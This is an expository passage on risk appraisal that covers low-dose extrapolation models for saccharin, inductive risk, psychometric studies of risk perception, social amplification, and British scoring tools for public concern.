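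**Assumptions about exposure** determine how much of a substance people are estimated to take in and which groups assessors examine. In 2024 EFSA used a "brand-loyal" scenario for saccharin, which assumes that consumers keep buying a product that contains it. How assessors treat **distributional effects** determines whether differences between people, regions or generations appear in the results. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Saccharin 'cancer risk'*, the US National Academy of Sciences judged in 1978 that the young were more at risk from saccharin because they drank so many diet soft drinks over long periods, a difference that an average for the whole population would have hidden.

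The remaining convention, **extrapolation from high to low doses**, can change an estimate more than any of the others.

### Three estimates from the same tumours

Researchers usually give laboratory animals far larger doses than people receive, because a small dose might cause too few tumours to detect. In a group of 50 animals, they can seldom distinguish fewer than about five tumours from those that would have occurred anyway. Assessors therefore use a mathematical model to estimate the tumour rate at low doses from the results at high ones.

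The chapter *Extrapolation From Study-Generated Data to Estimates of Human Risk* in OTA's report compares three such models. All of them start from an experiment in which half the animals develop tumours. If *d* is the dose as a fraction of the one used in that experiment, the models work as follows:

- The **one-hit model** assumes that a single event in a cell can start a cancer. The share of animals with tumours is 1 − e^(−0.693*d*), which at low doses is almost proportional to the dose.
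- The **log-logistic model** assumes that animals differ in how much they can tolerate, and gives a share of about 1/(1 + *d*^(−1.2)). At low doses the risk falls somewhat faster than the dose.
- The **log-normal model** also assumes differences in tolerance, but puts their logarithms on a bell curve. Each fourfold cut in the dose moves one standard deviation down the curve, so very few animals are sensitive to a tiny dose.

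Out of a million animals, roughly this many would then develop tumours:

| Dose | One-hit | Log-logistic | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 1/4 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| 1/16 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| 1/100 | 7,000 | 4,000 | 500 |
| 1/1,000 | 690 | 260 | 0.3 |

OTA's printed figure for the log-normal model at the lowest of these doses works out to 3.5 animals in a million, but the formula gives about 0.3.

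Down to a sixteenth of the original dose, the models' predictions differ by about one animal in a group of 50, so no experiment of practical size could show which model is right. But if a million people as sensitive as the animals received a thousandth of the original dose, the one-hit model would predict about 690 cancers, the log-logistic model about 260 and the log-normal model probably none.

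Even very large experiments can leave the risk at low doses uncertain. The US National Center for Toxicological Research gave 2-acetylaminofluorene, a known carcinogen, to about 24,000 mice to measure effects down to a tumour rate of 1 percent. One analyst, Carlborg, then calculated the dose that would give one mouse in a million liver cancer. He got 0.000045 parts per million with the one-hit model and 0.0045 with the Weibull model, a more flexible version of it. He thought the Weibull model fitted the data better. Another analyst, Gaylor, replied that several models fitted about equally well but predicted very different risks at low doses.

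Regulators still had to use some model. When the cancer assessors at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) replaced their model in 1980, they conceded that there was "no really solid scientific basis for any mathematical extrapolation model" at such low doses. The general practice was to assume that no dose of a carcinogen is completely safe, which OTA regarded as a policy decision to protect public health.

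Critics thought this caution went much too far for saccharin. Reason's *Sweet Truth* (1984), an article in an opinion magazine, cited results in which a dose 100 times smaller meant a tumour risk a million times smaller. The risk would then be proportional to the cube of the dose, whereas the Food and Drug Administration had assumed it was proportional to the dose itself. Later research gave the critics some support, since the 1996 review reported a threshold for the cell damage that seems to promote the tumours. Biological research can therefore sometimes narrow the choice of dose-response assumption when tumour counts don't settle it, but regulators had to decide about saccharin long before this research was complete.

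### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers call the problem behind these choices inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. In a classic 1953 paper, Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgements as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis with complete certainty, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

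Let *p* be the probability that an additive causes cancer, *M* the loss from allowing it if it does, and *F* the loss from banning it if it does not. Banning is better when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). If the two losses are equal, the regulator should require a probability above 50 percent. If wrongly allowing the additive is 19 times worse, any probability above 5 percent is enough. Two people who agree on the evidence can therefore disagree about whether it justifies a ban, because they weigh the two mistakes differently.

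If 100 animals receive 1,000 times the human dose and develop no extra tumours, OTA calculates that one can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of extra tumours in such animals is at most 4.5 percent. If risk is proportional to dose and people are as sensitive as the animals, that still allows for almost 10,000 cancers in a population of 220 million. Whether the study counts as evidence of safety depends partly on how many cancers one is prepared to risk overlooking.

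Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable each one is and let others decide. This fits Renn's division of labour, since assessors would supply the probabilities and managers would weigh the consequences. Jeffrey's advice is also good wherever the probabilities are reasonably firm.

But the probabilities can depend on a convention, as the three models show. An assessor could weight the models instead of choosing one. With a weight of only 10 percent on the one-hit model and 90 percent on the log-normal model, the expected number of cancers in the million people is still about 70, almost all from the one-hit model. The weights would largely determine the answer, and the tumour data do not supply them either.

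Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to earlier stages of research. A pathologist examining a borderline growth in a rat's liver has to decide whether to record it as a tumour, and each choice makes a different mistake more likely. Scientists cannot leave thousands of such decisions to a minister, but they can agree on a written rule for borderline cases.

The Codex principles published by FAO allow something similar. They call for assumptions that reflect the degree of uncertainty and the characteristics of the hazard. Assessors could therefore make more cautious assumptions about a possible carcinogen than about a possible cause of mild stomach ache.

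### Whether disclosure is enough

Renn accepts that conventions involve subjective judgement, but he argues that assessors cannot do without them and that they do not invalidate the results. He adds that managers and interested parties must know about the conventions and understand the reasons for them. He expects this knowledge to make people more cautious about what an assessment implies and clearer about the conditions under which it holds.

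Assessors need some conventions, but this does not justify any particular one. They can sometimes avoid a disputed assumption by asking a less ambitious question. One committee of the US National Academy of Sciences advised the EPA to stop estimating how many people a pesticide would kill unless it had reliable human data. The committee recommended using animal tests only to compare pesticides with one another. The US Office of Technology Assessment notes that any model will do for such a ranking as long as assessors apply it consistently. But a regulator cannot tell from the ranking whether even the least dangerous pesticide is safe enough.

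Some evidence also suggests that results based on conventions can be informative. OTA reproduced a comparison of six carcinogens for which both human and animal data existed. The animal tests predicted roughly the right rate of human tumours for three, including cigarette smoke. For the other three, the predictions were too high by factors of about 10, 50 and 500. Six substances are too few to establish a general rule, but the errors were on the cautious side.

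Still, Renn's claim that conventions leave the validity of results intact needs a qualification. An estimate of about 690 cancers can be valid if it is stated as conditional on the one-hit model being correct, but it is misleading without that condition. Naming the model in an appendix does little to help a minister who reads only the number. The choice of model hardly matters where the plausible models agree, as they do at a quarter of the experimental dose. When they differ by a factor of 2,000, assessors should report the range and say which assumption causes it.

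Disclosing the conventions also leaves open who should choose them. Renn would accept a consensus among experts or a joint decision by assessors and managers, whereas the Codex rules require managers to consult the interested parties first. Millstone argues that scientists have neither the competence nor the legitimacy to make policy judgements of this kind. His argument seems right for deciding how much cancer risk is acceptable, but less so for deciding whether a model makes biological sense, which few ministers could judge.

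The question of authority becomes harder when courts or trade bodies look to science for a neutral verdict. In *Risk Regulation Under the WTO SPS Agreement*, Peel argues that World Trade Organization disputes over health measures increasingly rely on science to settle questions of value, even though its authority rests on its supposed freedom from values. A government that chose a cautious model to protect public health might then have to defend that choice as though it were only a scientific finding.

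An agency could partly meet these objections by publishing its conventions, with a reason for each, and inviting challenges before it sees the results. When it reports its estimate, it could also give the figure under the main alternative convention. A consumer group that objected to the log-normal model would then know how much the model affected the estimate.

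## What concern assessment studies

In concern assessment, the second stage of Renn's risk appraisal, social scientists and economists study how people react to a risk. For an artificial sweetener, they would ask what parents, diabetics and drinks manufacturers think of it, and what a boycott would cost.

### Questions, methods and output

The IRGC's 2017 questions for this stage cover roughly four subjects:

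- what the various groups think, value and worry about, and how much responsibility they have for the risk
- whether biases in judgement affect their views
- how people respond to the risk, and whether they might mobilise politically
- how institutions and the media shape the concerns, and whether managers should expect conflict over values or over an unfair division of risks and benefits

Renn's methods suit different parts of this work. A survey can show how common a worry is, but only if the researchers already know which worries to ask about. A focus group, a moderated discussion among a few people, can reveal unexpected worries but not how common they are. Econometric analysis uses past data to estimate an effect, such as the fall in sales of diet drinks after an earlier scare. Economists can use a macroeconomic model to estimate how a ban would affect jobs and output in other industries.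 In a structured hearing, organised groups answer prepared questions. A bottler, for example, might explain how a recall would affect its contracts.

The 2017 revision adds social media and very large data sets as sources, but lists their inappropriate use as a possible failure of appraisal. For example, people who post about sweeteners are not a random sample of those who consume them.

The assessors then report on perceptions, social concerns and socio-economic effects. For the sweetener, they might report that parents fear effects on children decades from now, that few people trust the manufacturer's tests, and that a boycott is likely. Some agencies also use tools to turn such findings into scores. *Gauging Societal Concerns* (Mansfield, 2003) describes one such tool.

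### Research rather than participation

Renn keeps negotiation with stakeholders out of appraisal, which is meant to estimate a risk's consequences scientifically. People who answer a survey supply evidence for that estimate, but if they negotiate over a ban, they are trying to influence the decision. The separation also has a practical reason that Renn does not give. A good survey sample includes people who would never come to a meeting, and groups that expect their answers to count as votes have a motive to exaggerate.

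The boundary between concern assessment and involvement is hard to keep in practice, since a structured hearing puts assessors and interested parties in the same room. The IRGC's own example, the North Sea herring fishery, also blurs it. The fishery collapsed in 1975 and reopened in 1981. When stocks ran low again in 1995, regulators quickly imposed quotas, and by 2003 the stock had recovered without a closure. The IRGC credits this partly to an assessment of fishermen's and the industry's concerns, but adds that those affected took part in the decision on quotas, which Renn would call involvement. The example also cannot show how much the assessment or the involvement contributed beyond the effect of the quotas.

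### Rating thirty hazards

Much of the research behind concern assessment is psychometric, meaning that psychologists measure attitudes with numerical scales. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters (an American civic organisation) and their husbands to judge 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power.

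Some participants judged benefits and others judged risks. Those judging risks considered the chance of dying, ranked the 30 items, and gave the least risky a score of 10. They scored the rest in proportion, so a score of 200 meant an item was twenty times as risky as the least risky one. All participants then rated every item on nine seven-point scales, such as how new the risk was and how much people dreaded it.

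Many of the ratings were correlated. For example, participants tended to see new risks as poorly understood. The researchers therefore used factor analysis, a statistical technique that replaces overlapping measures with a few underlying dimensions. They found two, which later became known as unknown risk and dread risk. In 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study online with 75 American adults and found two similar dimensions (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016).

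The table gives the loadings from both studies. A loading runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely a scale follows a factor. Positive loadings go with the property named on the left.

| | Unknown, 1978 | Dread, 1978 | Unknown, 2013 | Dread, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Delayed | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Not known to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
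| Not known to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Uncontrollable | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| New | 0.87 | −0.14 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Catastrophic | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

In 1978 the unknown factor accounted for 59 percent of the variance in the average ratings and the dread factor for 21 percent. In 2013 the shares were 47 and 37 percent. In the original data, the feeling of dread was associated almost equally with both factors, and Fischhoff and his co-authors at first called the second factor "severity". The familiar account of two distinct dimensions fits the later data better. But Fox-Glassman and Weber acknowledge that both samples were too small to compare the numbers reliably.

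### Perceived risk and deaths

*Rating the Risks*, a 1979 article by the same team, compared risk ratings with the best available estimates of annual deaths, which the team found for 25 of the 30 items. The raters were League members, students, Active Club members and experts. The correlation was 0.92 for the experts but only 0.62 for the League, 0.56 for the Active Club and 0.50 for the students. Squaring these correlations shows that the death estimates account for about 85 percent of the variance in the experts' ratings and 38 percent in the League's.

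League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item, while the Active Club put it eighth. The experts rated it much lower than the lay groups did but rated surgery, swimming and X-rays higher.

To test whether lay people had the wrong death tolls in mind, Slovic's team asked them to estimate the annual deaths. According to Mansfield, these estimates ranked the activities much as the experts did, but had only a low to moderate correlation with the same people's risk ratings. If they had only misjudged the number of deaths, their risk ratings would have matched their own estimates. The lay participants seem to have meant something more than annual deaths by "risk", even though the instructions concerned the chance of dying.

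The potential for disaster partly explained how people judged risk. The researchers asked participants how many times more people would die in a disastrous year than in an average one. For nuclear power, almost 40 percent of the answers implied more than 10,000 deaths, and over 25 percent implied at least 100,000. The official Reactor Safety Study had estimated 3,300 prompt deaths in the worst credible accident. Disaster potential could explain most of the high risk rating for nuclear power, but it mattered little for most of the other items. People's own death estimates for normal and disastrous years, combined with their ratings of dread and lethality, predicted the risk judgements of League members and students almost perfectly. None of the nine scales was related to the experts' judgements.

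### What changed by 2013

The order of the risks changed little between 1978 and 2013. The rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.83, and handguns and nuclear power ranked highest in 2013. Dread and the unknown factor together accounted for 60 percent of the variance in average perceived risk. Perceived risk rose with a hazard's score on dread and fell with its score on the unknown factor, which does not fit the common summary that people fear whatever is unfamiliar.

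In the original 1978 study, participants wanted larger reductions for risks they rated higher, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups. In 2013 the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. Participants rated handguns the riskiest, yet on average considered the current level of that risk about acceptable. A concern assessor therefore cannot infer a demand for regulation from a high risk rating, and has to ask about that demand separately.

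### Averages and individuals

Lennart Sjöberg, a psychologist at the Stockholm School of Economics, objected that such results depend on averaging. In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), he calculated that the psychometric model explains only around 20 percent of the variance in raw data. The figure is perhaps 15 percent for people's tolerance of a risk or their demand to reduce it, according to *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* in Times Higher Education. *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* attributes the model's apparent power to "a statistical illusion" created by averaging.

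A simplified calculation shows how much averaging can increase the share of variance that dread explains. Suppose that dread completely determines the average rating of each hazard, that differences between hazards have a variance of 1, and that independent differences between people rating the same hazard have a variance of 4. Dread then explains 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent, of the variance in the raw ratings. Averaging the same ratings over 75 people reduces the variance from personal differences to 4/75, so dread explains 1/(1 + 4/75), or about 95 percent, of the variance in the averages.

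Both percentages would be correct, but they measure different things. The averages show why a group worries more about nuclear power than about bicycles, but not why one resident opposes a nuclear waste site and her neighbour does not. An agency with a single disputed site usually needs to know why residents differ.

Sjöberg also thinks the usual scales omit an important factor, which is whether people see a risk as "unnatural". Adding this factor improved the model considerably, and *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (Sjöberg, 2002) describes the sense that a technology tampers with nature as important to whether people accept it. A survey on food additives that asked only about dread and novelty could miss this objection.

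Defenders of the model have responded to the statistical criticism. *Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm* (2007) accepts that averaging hides differences between people and inflates the relationships. But it points out that most studies that avoided averaging had also switched from comparing hazards to comparing people, so it was unclear which change had weakened the results. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) concludes that factors of this type explain more about individuals than researchers had thought. The two factors in that analysis were catastrophic potential and social and personal exposure, so the result supports the general approach more than the original two factors.

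The replies weaken the charge of illusion, but average ratings still do not show how individuals judge risks. Fox-Glassman and Weber also used averages and concede that averaging loses detail. Their participants agreed only moderately on how to rank the risks, scoring 0.37 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The League members, a more uniform group, had scored 0.50.

### Heuristics

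Psychologists have also studied how people estimate probabilities when they have no statistics. People use heuristics, or mental shortcuts, which often work but can lead to consistent errors. With the availability heuristic, people judge an event to be likely if examples come easily to mind. Renn gives the example of a person who overestimates the danger of lightning because they knew somebody killed by it. Similarly, purchases of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake and decline as memories fade.

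*Judged frequency of lethal events*, by Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues, found that people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. People also exaggerate the frequency of particular causes. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that participants judged homicide to be about as common as death from stroke, which killed about 11 times as many people.

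Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number one has just seen. In the same research, one group was first told that motor accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, and a second group was told that electrocution killed 1,000. Both figures were accurate. The second group gave lower estimates for most other causes of death, in some cases by a factor of five. Renn uses the term more loosely to include associations, as when the word "incinerating" makes people think of dioxins even if a plant cannot release them.

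Renn adds two patterns about the size of losses. People mind a steady toll less than a single disaster, so they largely tolerate road deaths that would cause outrage if they all happened on one day. When losses are very uncertain, people's estimates drift towards the middle of the losses they know about, which makes small risks look larger and large ones smaller. The IRGC's later list includes a preference for the status quo and a tendency to dismiss information that conflicts with existing beliefs.

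Experts can be overconfident too. Seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven ranges did.

Heuristics also complicate the measurement of concern. When people estimated directly how many of every 100,000 influenza patients die, their average answer was 393. When they learned that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and estimated how many die, the average was 4,800, or 6 per 100,000. An assessor who used only one of these questions would badly misjudge how dangerous people think influenza is. Sjöberg thinks heuristics account for only a minor part of risk perception. They could still cause large errors in estimates of deaths, since perceived risk depends on much else.

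### Five mental patterns

Renn argues that people combine the various characteristics of a risk into a few familiar images. He compares these to drawers in a filing cabinet, into which most people try to put any new risk they hear about. He names five, with examples but little explanation:

- **Immediate threat**, such as nuclear energy or a large dam, where people picture a sudden disaster.
- **Fate**, such as a natural disaster, which seems beyond anyone's control.
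- **Personal challenge**, such as a dangerous sport, where testing one's own strength is part of the appeal.
- **Gamble**, such as a lottery or the stock exchange, where people weigh a possible gain against a loss.
- **Insidious danger**, such as food additives, radiation or viruses, where the harm is hidden and any sign of it may be an early warning.

The patterns could help an assessor interpret what people say in a focus group. A climber who accepts a high chance of death but refuses to eat a preservative may see the climb as a challenge and the preservative as an insidious danger. If so, telling him that climbing kills more people would not address his concern about the preservative.

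These categories overlap, however. Renn lists nuclear energy as an immediate threat but the radiation it produces as an insidious danger. Two residents could also see the same flood differently, one as fate and the other as official negligence, which is not on the list. The list is probably most useful as a source of interview questions.

The effects of some characteristics behind the patterns are also less settled than Renn's account suggests. He writes that people take a risk less seriously if they believe they can control it, which is why they may worry more about additives than about sweets. In the 2013 study, lack of control was associated with dread. But when Fox-Glassman and Weber held the other eight scales constant, more controllable hazards received higher risk ratings. Neither result is firm, because the nine scales overlap and the study covered only 30 hazards.

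### The social amplification of risk

Reactions to a risk can cause losses of their own. Researchers call the process behind this the social amplification of risk, a concept that Renn takes from work by Roger Kasperson and colleagues. For a sweetener, it might run as follows:

1. A laboratory reports tumours in rats that ate very large amounts of the sweetener.
2. Newspapers and campaign groups repeat the finding, often without the dose.
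3. Readers interpret it through what they already believe, and many see an insidious danger.
4. They stop buying the product, complain to the regulator or join a protest.
5. The manufacturer loses sales and faces lawsuits, insurers raise their prices, and people lose confidence in the food agency.
6. The losses and the distrust lead to demands for new rules, which produce further coverage.

The initial event can be a public discussion of risk as well as an accident. When scientists working on recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms) publicly discussed remote risks of contamination, the most frightening scenarios received the most publicity. People can also interpret the same event differently. Slovic and his co-authors observed that the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island convinced some people that a catastrophic meltdown was possible and others that the safety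 systems worked.

In the opposite process, which Renn calls attenuation, the media and institutions pay little attention to a danger, so people may take too few precautions and the physical harm continues. A concern assessment should therefore look for serious risks that people ignore as well as small risks that alarm them.

Combs and Slovic measured the media step by counting reports of deaths in two American newspapers on opposite coasts, in alternate months over a year. Summarising the results, Slovic and colleagues report that diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicides, but the papers carried about three times as many articles on homicides. Each homicide death therefore received roughly 300 times as many articles as each death from disease. Diabetes and emphysema rarely appeared. The correlation between the number of deaths reported and the number people estimated was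 about 0.70. With the true death rates held constant, it rose to 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other.

This is good evidence that coverage and public judgement were distorted in similar ways, but it does not show that the papers caused the errors. As Slovic and his co-authors point out, editors may have printed what readers already found important. Sjöberg's review found no clear evidence that media content shapes risk perception. The newspaper study also did not cover the later steps, so it cannot show whether the extra attention to homicide led to lost business, distrust or new laws. To test the whole chain, researchers would have to follow one event over time, measure coverage, opinion, behaviour and financial losses, and compare it with a similar event that attracted little attention.

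## Instruments for scoring public concern

A concern assessment can leave an agency with hundreds of pages of interviews, survey results and press cuttings, which are hard to compare from one risk to the next. Around 2000, British and German bodies developed instruments to summarize this material. The instruments drew on psychometric research into dread and unfamiliarity, but they scored different things, and the bodies disagreed about whether to combine the scores.

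### The Treasury's six indicators

HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, published one instrument in an annex to *Managing risks to the public* (2005), its guidance for officials whose policies affect public safety. The instrument has six indicators, two each for the hazard, its effects and its management. Officials score each indicator from level 1 (least concern) to level 5 (most concern). The table paraphrases three of the five levels.

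| | Indicator | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Familiarity | High across society | Uneven | None, a wholly new risk |
| Hazard | Understanding | Widespread and detailed | Detailed, but only in certain groups | Poor among everyone |
| Effects | Equity | Fair shares of harm and reward | Fair shares of reward but not of harm | A small minority gains at extreme cost to everyone else |
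| Effects | Dread | Trivial, temporary harm | Serious, long-term harm that seems natural | Catastrophic, permanent, highly feared harm |
| Management | Control | Voluntary and fully under people's own control | Imposed, but mostly under their own control | Imposed and completely out of their control |
| Management | Trust | People trust both the manager and the creator of the risk | They trust the manager but have doubts about the creator | They trust neither |

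Each indicator has prompt questions. For familiarity, officials consider whether people know the hazard first-hand, from credible reports or only from anecdote. For equity, they consider whether the likely victims would attract sympathy and whether those who cause the risk profit from it. The dread prompts cover hidden and delayed effects, which people usually fear more. The trust prompts include whether the organisation creating the risk could gain by cutting costs.

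The evidence can come from interviews, focus groups, surveys or media coverage. HM Treasury intends the prompts mainly for a facilitator and not as a questionnaire. It also warns that people interpret simple questions differently, and cites a test by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. An American survey had asked how likely a person was to catch the AIDS virus by sharing plates, forks or glasses with someone who had AIDS. Fischhoff asked people what they had taken this to mean. Most (82 percent) had pictured sharing during a meal, but 39 percent had assumed a single occasion, 20 percent several occasions and 28 percent routine sharing. People answering the original question were therefore estimating several different risks.

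In one method that HM Treasury recommends, an interviewer starts with very open questions about what people know, then asks about exposure, effects and ways to reduce the harm. The interviewer goes through the indicators only later, to see whether anything is missing. People may also sort random photographs by their relevance to the topic and explain their choices, which can reveal associations that had not occurred to the experts. Facilitators should ask how concerned people are overall, before and after the exercise, and whether anything else worries them.

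These extra questions matter because an indicator score does not always match the level of concern. HM Treasury notes that people who are completely unaware of a risk may worry about it less, yet such a risk would score 5 for familiarity. Fox-Glassman and Weber likewise found that the more unknown a hazard was, the lower its perceived risk. When Renn cited a late 2004 draft of the tool in the white paper, nobody had yet reported any practical experience with it.

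### Crop spraying scored for two groups

Suppose a farm sprays pesticide on fields beside a village. Officials hold separate discussions with local farmers and with villagers whose gardens border the fields. The scores and reasons in this example are illustrative.

| Indicator | Farmers | Villagers |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 1: they spray every season | 2: most have smelled the spray for years |
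| Understanding | 2: all know the safety rules, and a few know the chemistry | 4: a few have read about some of the products |
| Equity | 4: they handle the chemicals while supermarkets take the profit | 4: they breathe the spray while the farm takes the profit |
| Dread | 2: they think of poisoning, which doctors can treat | 4: they think of permanent harm to children |
| Control | 2: they choose to spray but cannot control the wind | 4: they can shut the windows but cannot choose the day |
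| Trust | 1: they trust the regulator and one another | 3: they trust the regulator but have doubts about the farm |

The two groups differ by two levels on understanding, dread, control and trust. They have the same score on equity but for different reasons, so a measure that helps one group could annoy the other. For example, an unsprayed strip along the gardens would protect the villagers, but the farmers would lose part of their crop.

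HM Treasury suggests responses for each indicator. If experts understand a risk well, better information may be enough to improve public understanding, but if they do not, research and more caution may be needed. People who lack control may need a chance to consent or more say in decisions. Fear is usually deep-seated, so officials may have to offer reassurance even when the evidence does not justify stricter controls. In the village, a text message before each spraying would give people a little more control. A public list of the products would help them understand the risk, and it should probably come from the regulator, whom the villagers trust more than the farm.

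Some cases do not fit the scales. An airline passenger chooses to fly but has no control over the aircraft, and the control scale has no level for voluntary risks that people cannot control. Officials would have to pick the nearest level and record why.

### Why the Treasury tool has no total

In the example, the farmers' scores add up to 12 and the villagers' to 21, but HM Treasury advises against calculating such totals. It gives two main reasons. The indicators are not independent, so one issue may raise several scores. A total also hides where the concern comes from and how the groups differ.

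Suppose the farm refuses to reveal what it sprays. Its secrecy could worsen the villagers' scores for understanding, dread and trust. If publishing the list lowered each score by one level, the total would drop from 21 to 18, as if the farm had dealt with three grievances instead of one.

HM Treasury does not mention that the levels on its scales only rank concern from lower to higher. The step from level 1 to level 2 on trust may not represent as much extra concern as the step from level 4 to level 5 on dread, but adding the scores treats the two steps as equal.

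### Whether the tool is still in force

In 2005 HM Treasury told officials to assess public concern, but it never required them to use the tool.

The tool's current status is unclear. It supplemented the 2003 edition of the Green Book, the government's manual for appraising policies and projects. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), a web page updated in February 2026, lists all previous editions as withdrawn. The current edition, HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* (2026), has a four-step appraisal process, and none of the steps is a separate concern assessment. But supplementary guidance still accompanies the manual, so the withdrawal of the 2003 edition does not by itself cancel the tool. An undated catalogue for the construction industry marks as current some HM Treasury guidance that matches the 2005 document's description, but this is weak evidence because the entry does not show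 when it was last checked.

*The Orange Book Management of Risk*, HM Treasury's guide to risk management in government, still says that officials who lead on a policy should find out what the public is concerned about and why. The wording in a version updated in June 2025 is almost the same as in 2005. However, this is one of the guide's supporting principles, which are advisory, and it does not prescribe a method, so officials have no clear instruction to use this tool. The November 2026 update to HM Treasury's *Orange Book* page names four related guides that the ministry deleted as out of date, and the 2005 guidance is not among them.

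### The Health and Safety Executive's model

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, commissioned a model that does produce an overall score. Mansfield, of the consultancy AEA Technology, described it in 2003. The developers found plenty of research on what makes people worry about a risk, but little on how much each factor contributes. So they built the model from first principles in a spreadsheet, then compared its results with published findings.

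The model has 26 parameters, such as the vulnerability of the people affected, disagreement between experts and a history of poor management. Users score each from 1 (low concern) to 7 (high concern), using short descriptions of levels 1, 4 and 7. The developers considered more objective measures, such as newspaper column inches, but could not find suitable data for many parameters. Such measures would also have been useless for emerging issues that the press had not yet noticed.

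The parameters feed into three conditions, all of which the developers thought necessary for concern across society:

- People feel unable to make an informed choice to avoid or control the risk.
- Enough people feel that they, their peers or their values are at risk.
- The risk has some worrying characteristic, such as dread, unfairness or a lack of trust.

The scores are combined through gates that resemble the logical operators AND and OR. An AND gate gives a high result only if every input is high, whereas one high input can be enough for an OR gate. Because the scores are not probabilities, the developers could not combine them using the ordinary rules of probability. They tried several formulas and chose those that kept every result between 1 and 7 and best matched how they wanted each gate to behave.

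Mansfield leaves the details to a separate HSE research report, but the logic can be shown with a simple substitute in which an AND gate returns its lowest input and an OR gate its highest. If a rare and horrible disease scores 6 for lack of informed choice, 2 for the number of people who feel at risk and 7 for worrying characteristics, the AND gate returns 2, although the average score is 5. On this logic, a disease that people dread causes little concern across society if hardly anyone feels exposed to it.

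### Equal scores with different profiles

Besides the overall score, the model produces a profile of six factors, which users can draw as a spider diagram. Mansfield compares two unnamed issues with overall scores of 5.22 and 5.20. Dread played a larger part in the first issue, and distrust of the available knowledge in the second.

The stand-in rule shows how this can happen. In these illustrative figures, an OR gate takes the highest of the last four factors, and an AND gate then takes the lowest of that result and the first two factors.

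| Factor | Issue A | Issue B |
|---|---|---|
| No informed choice | 5 | 5 |
| Large perceived risk | 5 | 5 |
| Dread | 6 | 2 |
| Inequity | 3 | 3 |
| No trust in knowledge | 2 | 6 |
| No trust in managers | 3 | 4 |
| **Overall score** | **5** | **5** |

Mansfield's list of possible responses includes safer design and independent checks of the evidence. Safer design would suit issue A, where people fear what might happen. Independent checks would be a better start for issue B, because safer design could cost a great deal and still leave people doubting what the experts tell them.

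Mansfield warns against using small differences in the overall score to distinguish between issues. He would use the score only to class an issue broadly as low, moderate or high concern, by comparing it with familiar issues. An agency deciding how to respond to the concern needs the profile.

### The workshop test

HSE tested the model at a one-day workshop for its own staff, who worked in three groups on eleven cases:

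- gas pipelines, fairgrounds, stress and asbestos
- large stores of liquefied gas, a nuclear power station, hospital infections and adventure activities
- railway collisions, railway overcrowding and the contained use of genetically modified organisms

The organisers compared the results with one another and with an initial intuitive ranking of the cases. According to Mansfield, the participants were very positive and thought the model covered all the relevant factors. They thought its main value was the discussion that scoring required. He gives no figures for how closely the model's scores matched the intuitive ranking.

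The workshop is weak evidence that the model measures public concern. A match with the intuitive ranking would show that the model reproduces what regulators expect, but regulators may misjudge public concern. No two groups scored the same case, so the workshop could not show whether different groups would reach similar scores. The developers then used the findings to adjust the guidance and some of the formulas, so the workshop was not an independent test of the final version.

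Mansfield acknowledges that there were no other models of societal concern to compare directly with this one and no hard data to calibrate it. The developers relied instead on study groups and some published psychometric results. He suggests a review by academic experts, tests on more issues, and surveys designed to set the weights. Until someone does this work, a score of 5 means only that the model ranks an issue above one that scores 3. It does not correspond to a particular level of worry or likelihood of protest.

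### Mobilisation as a property of a risk

The German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU) gave more attention to what people might do when worried. In its 1998 report on global environmental risks, *World in Transition*, the council sorted risks into classes and assigned strategies to each.

Renn lists the eight criteria that the council used to characterise risks. Seven concern the harm and how much people know about it: the extent of damage, its probability, the uncertainty, how widely the damage spreads, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible and how long it takes to appear. The eighth, the potential for mobilisation, concerns whether the risk will provoke conflict or outrage. Klinke and Renn describe this as a violation of people's interests and values that leads to social conflict and psychological reactions.

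A single rating for all of this would combine a cause, a feeling and an action. After many experts and risk managers had discussed the council's proposal, a suggestion emerged to divide the criterion into four elements:

- **Inequity**: an unjust distribution of risks and benefits over time, between places or between people of different social status.
- **Psychological stress**: discomfort about the risk or its source, which researchers can measure on psychometric scales.
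- **Potential for conflict**: the degree of political or public pressure on regulators.
- **Spill-over effects**: damage in other fields after a highly symbolic loss, for example in financial markets or to the credibility of the institutions in charge.

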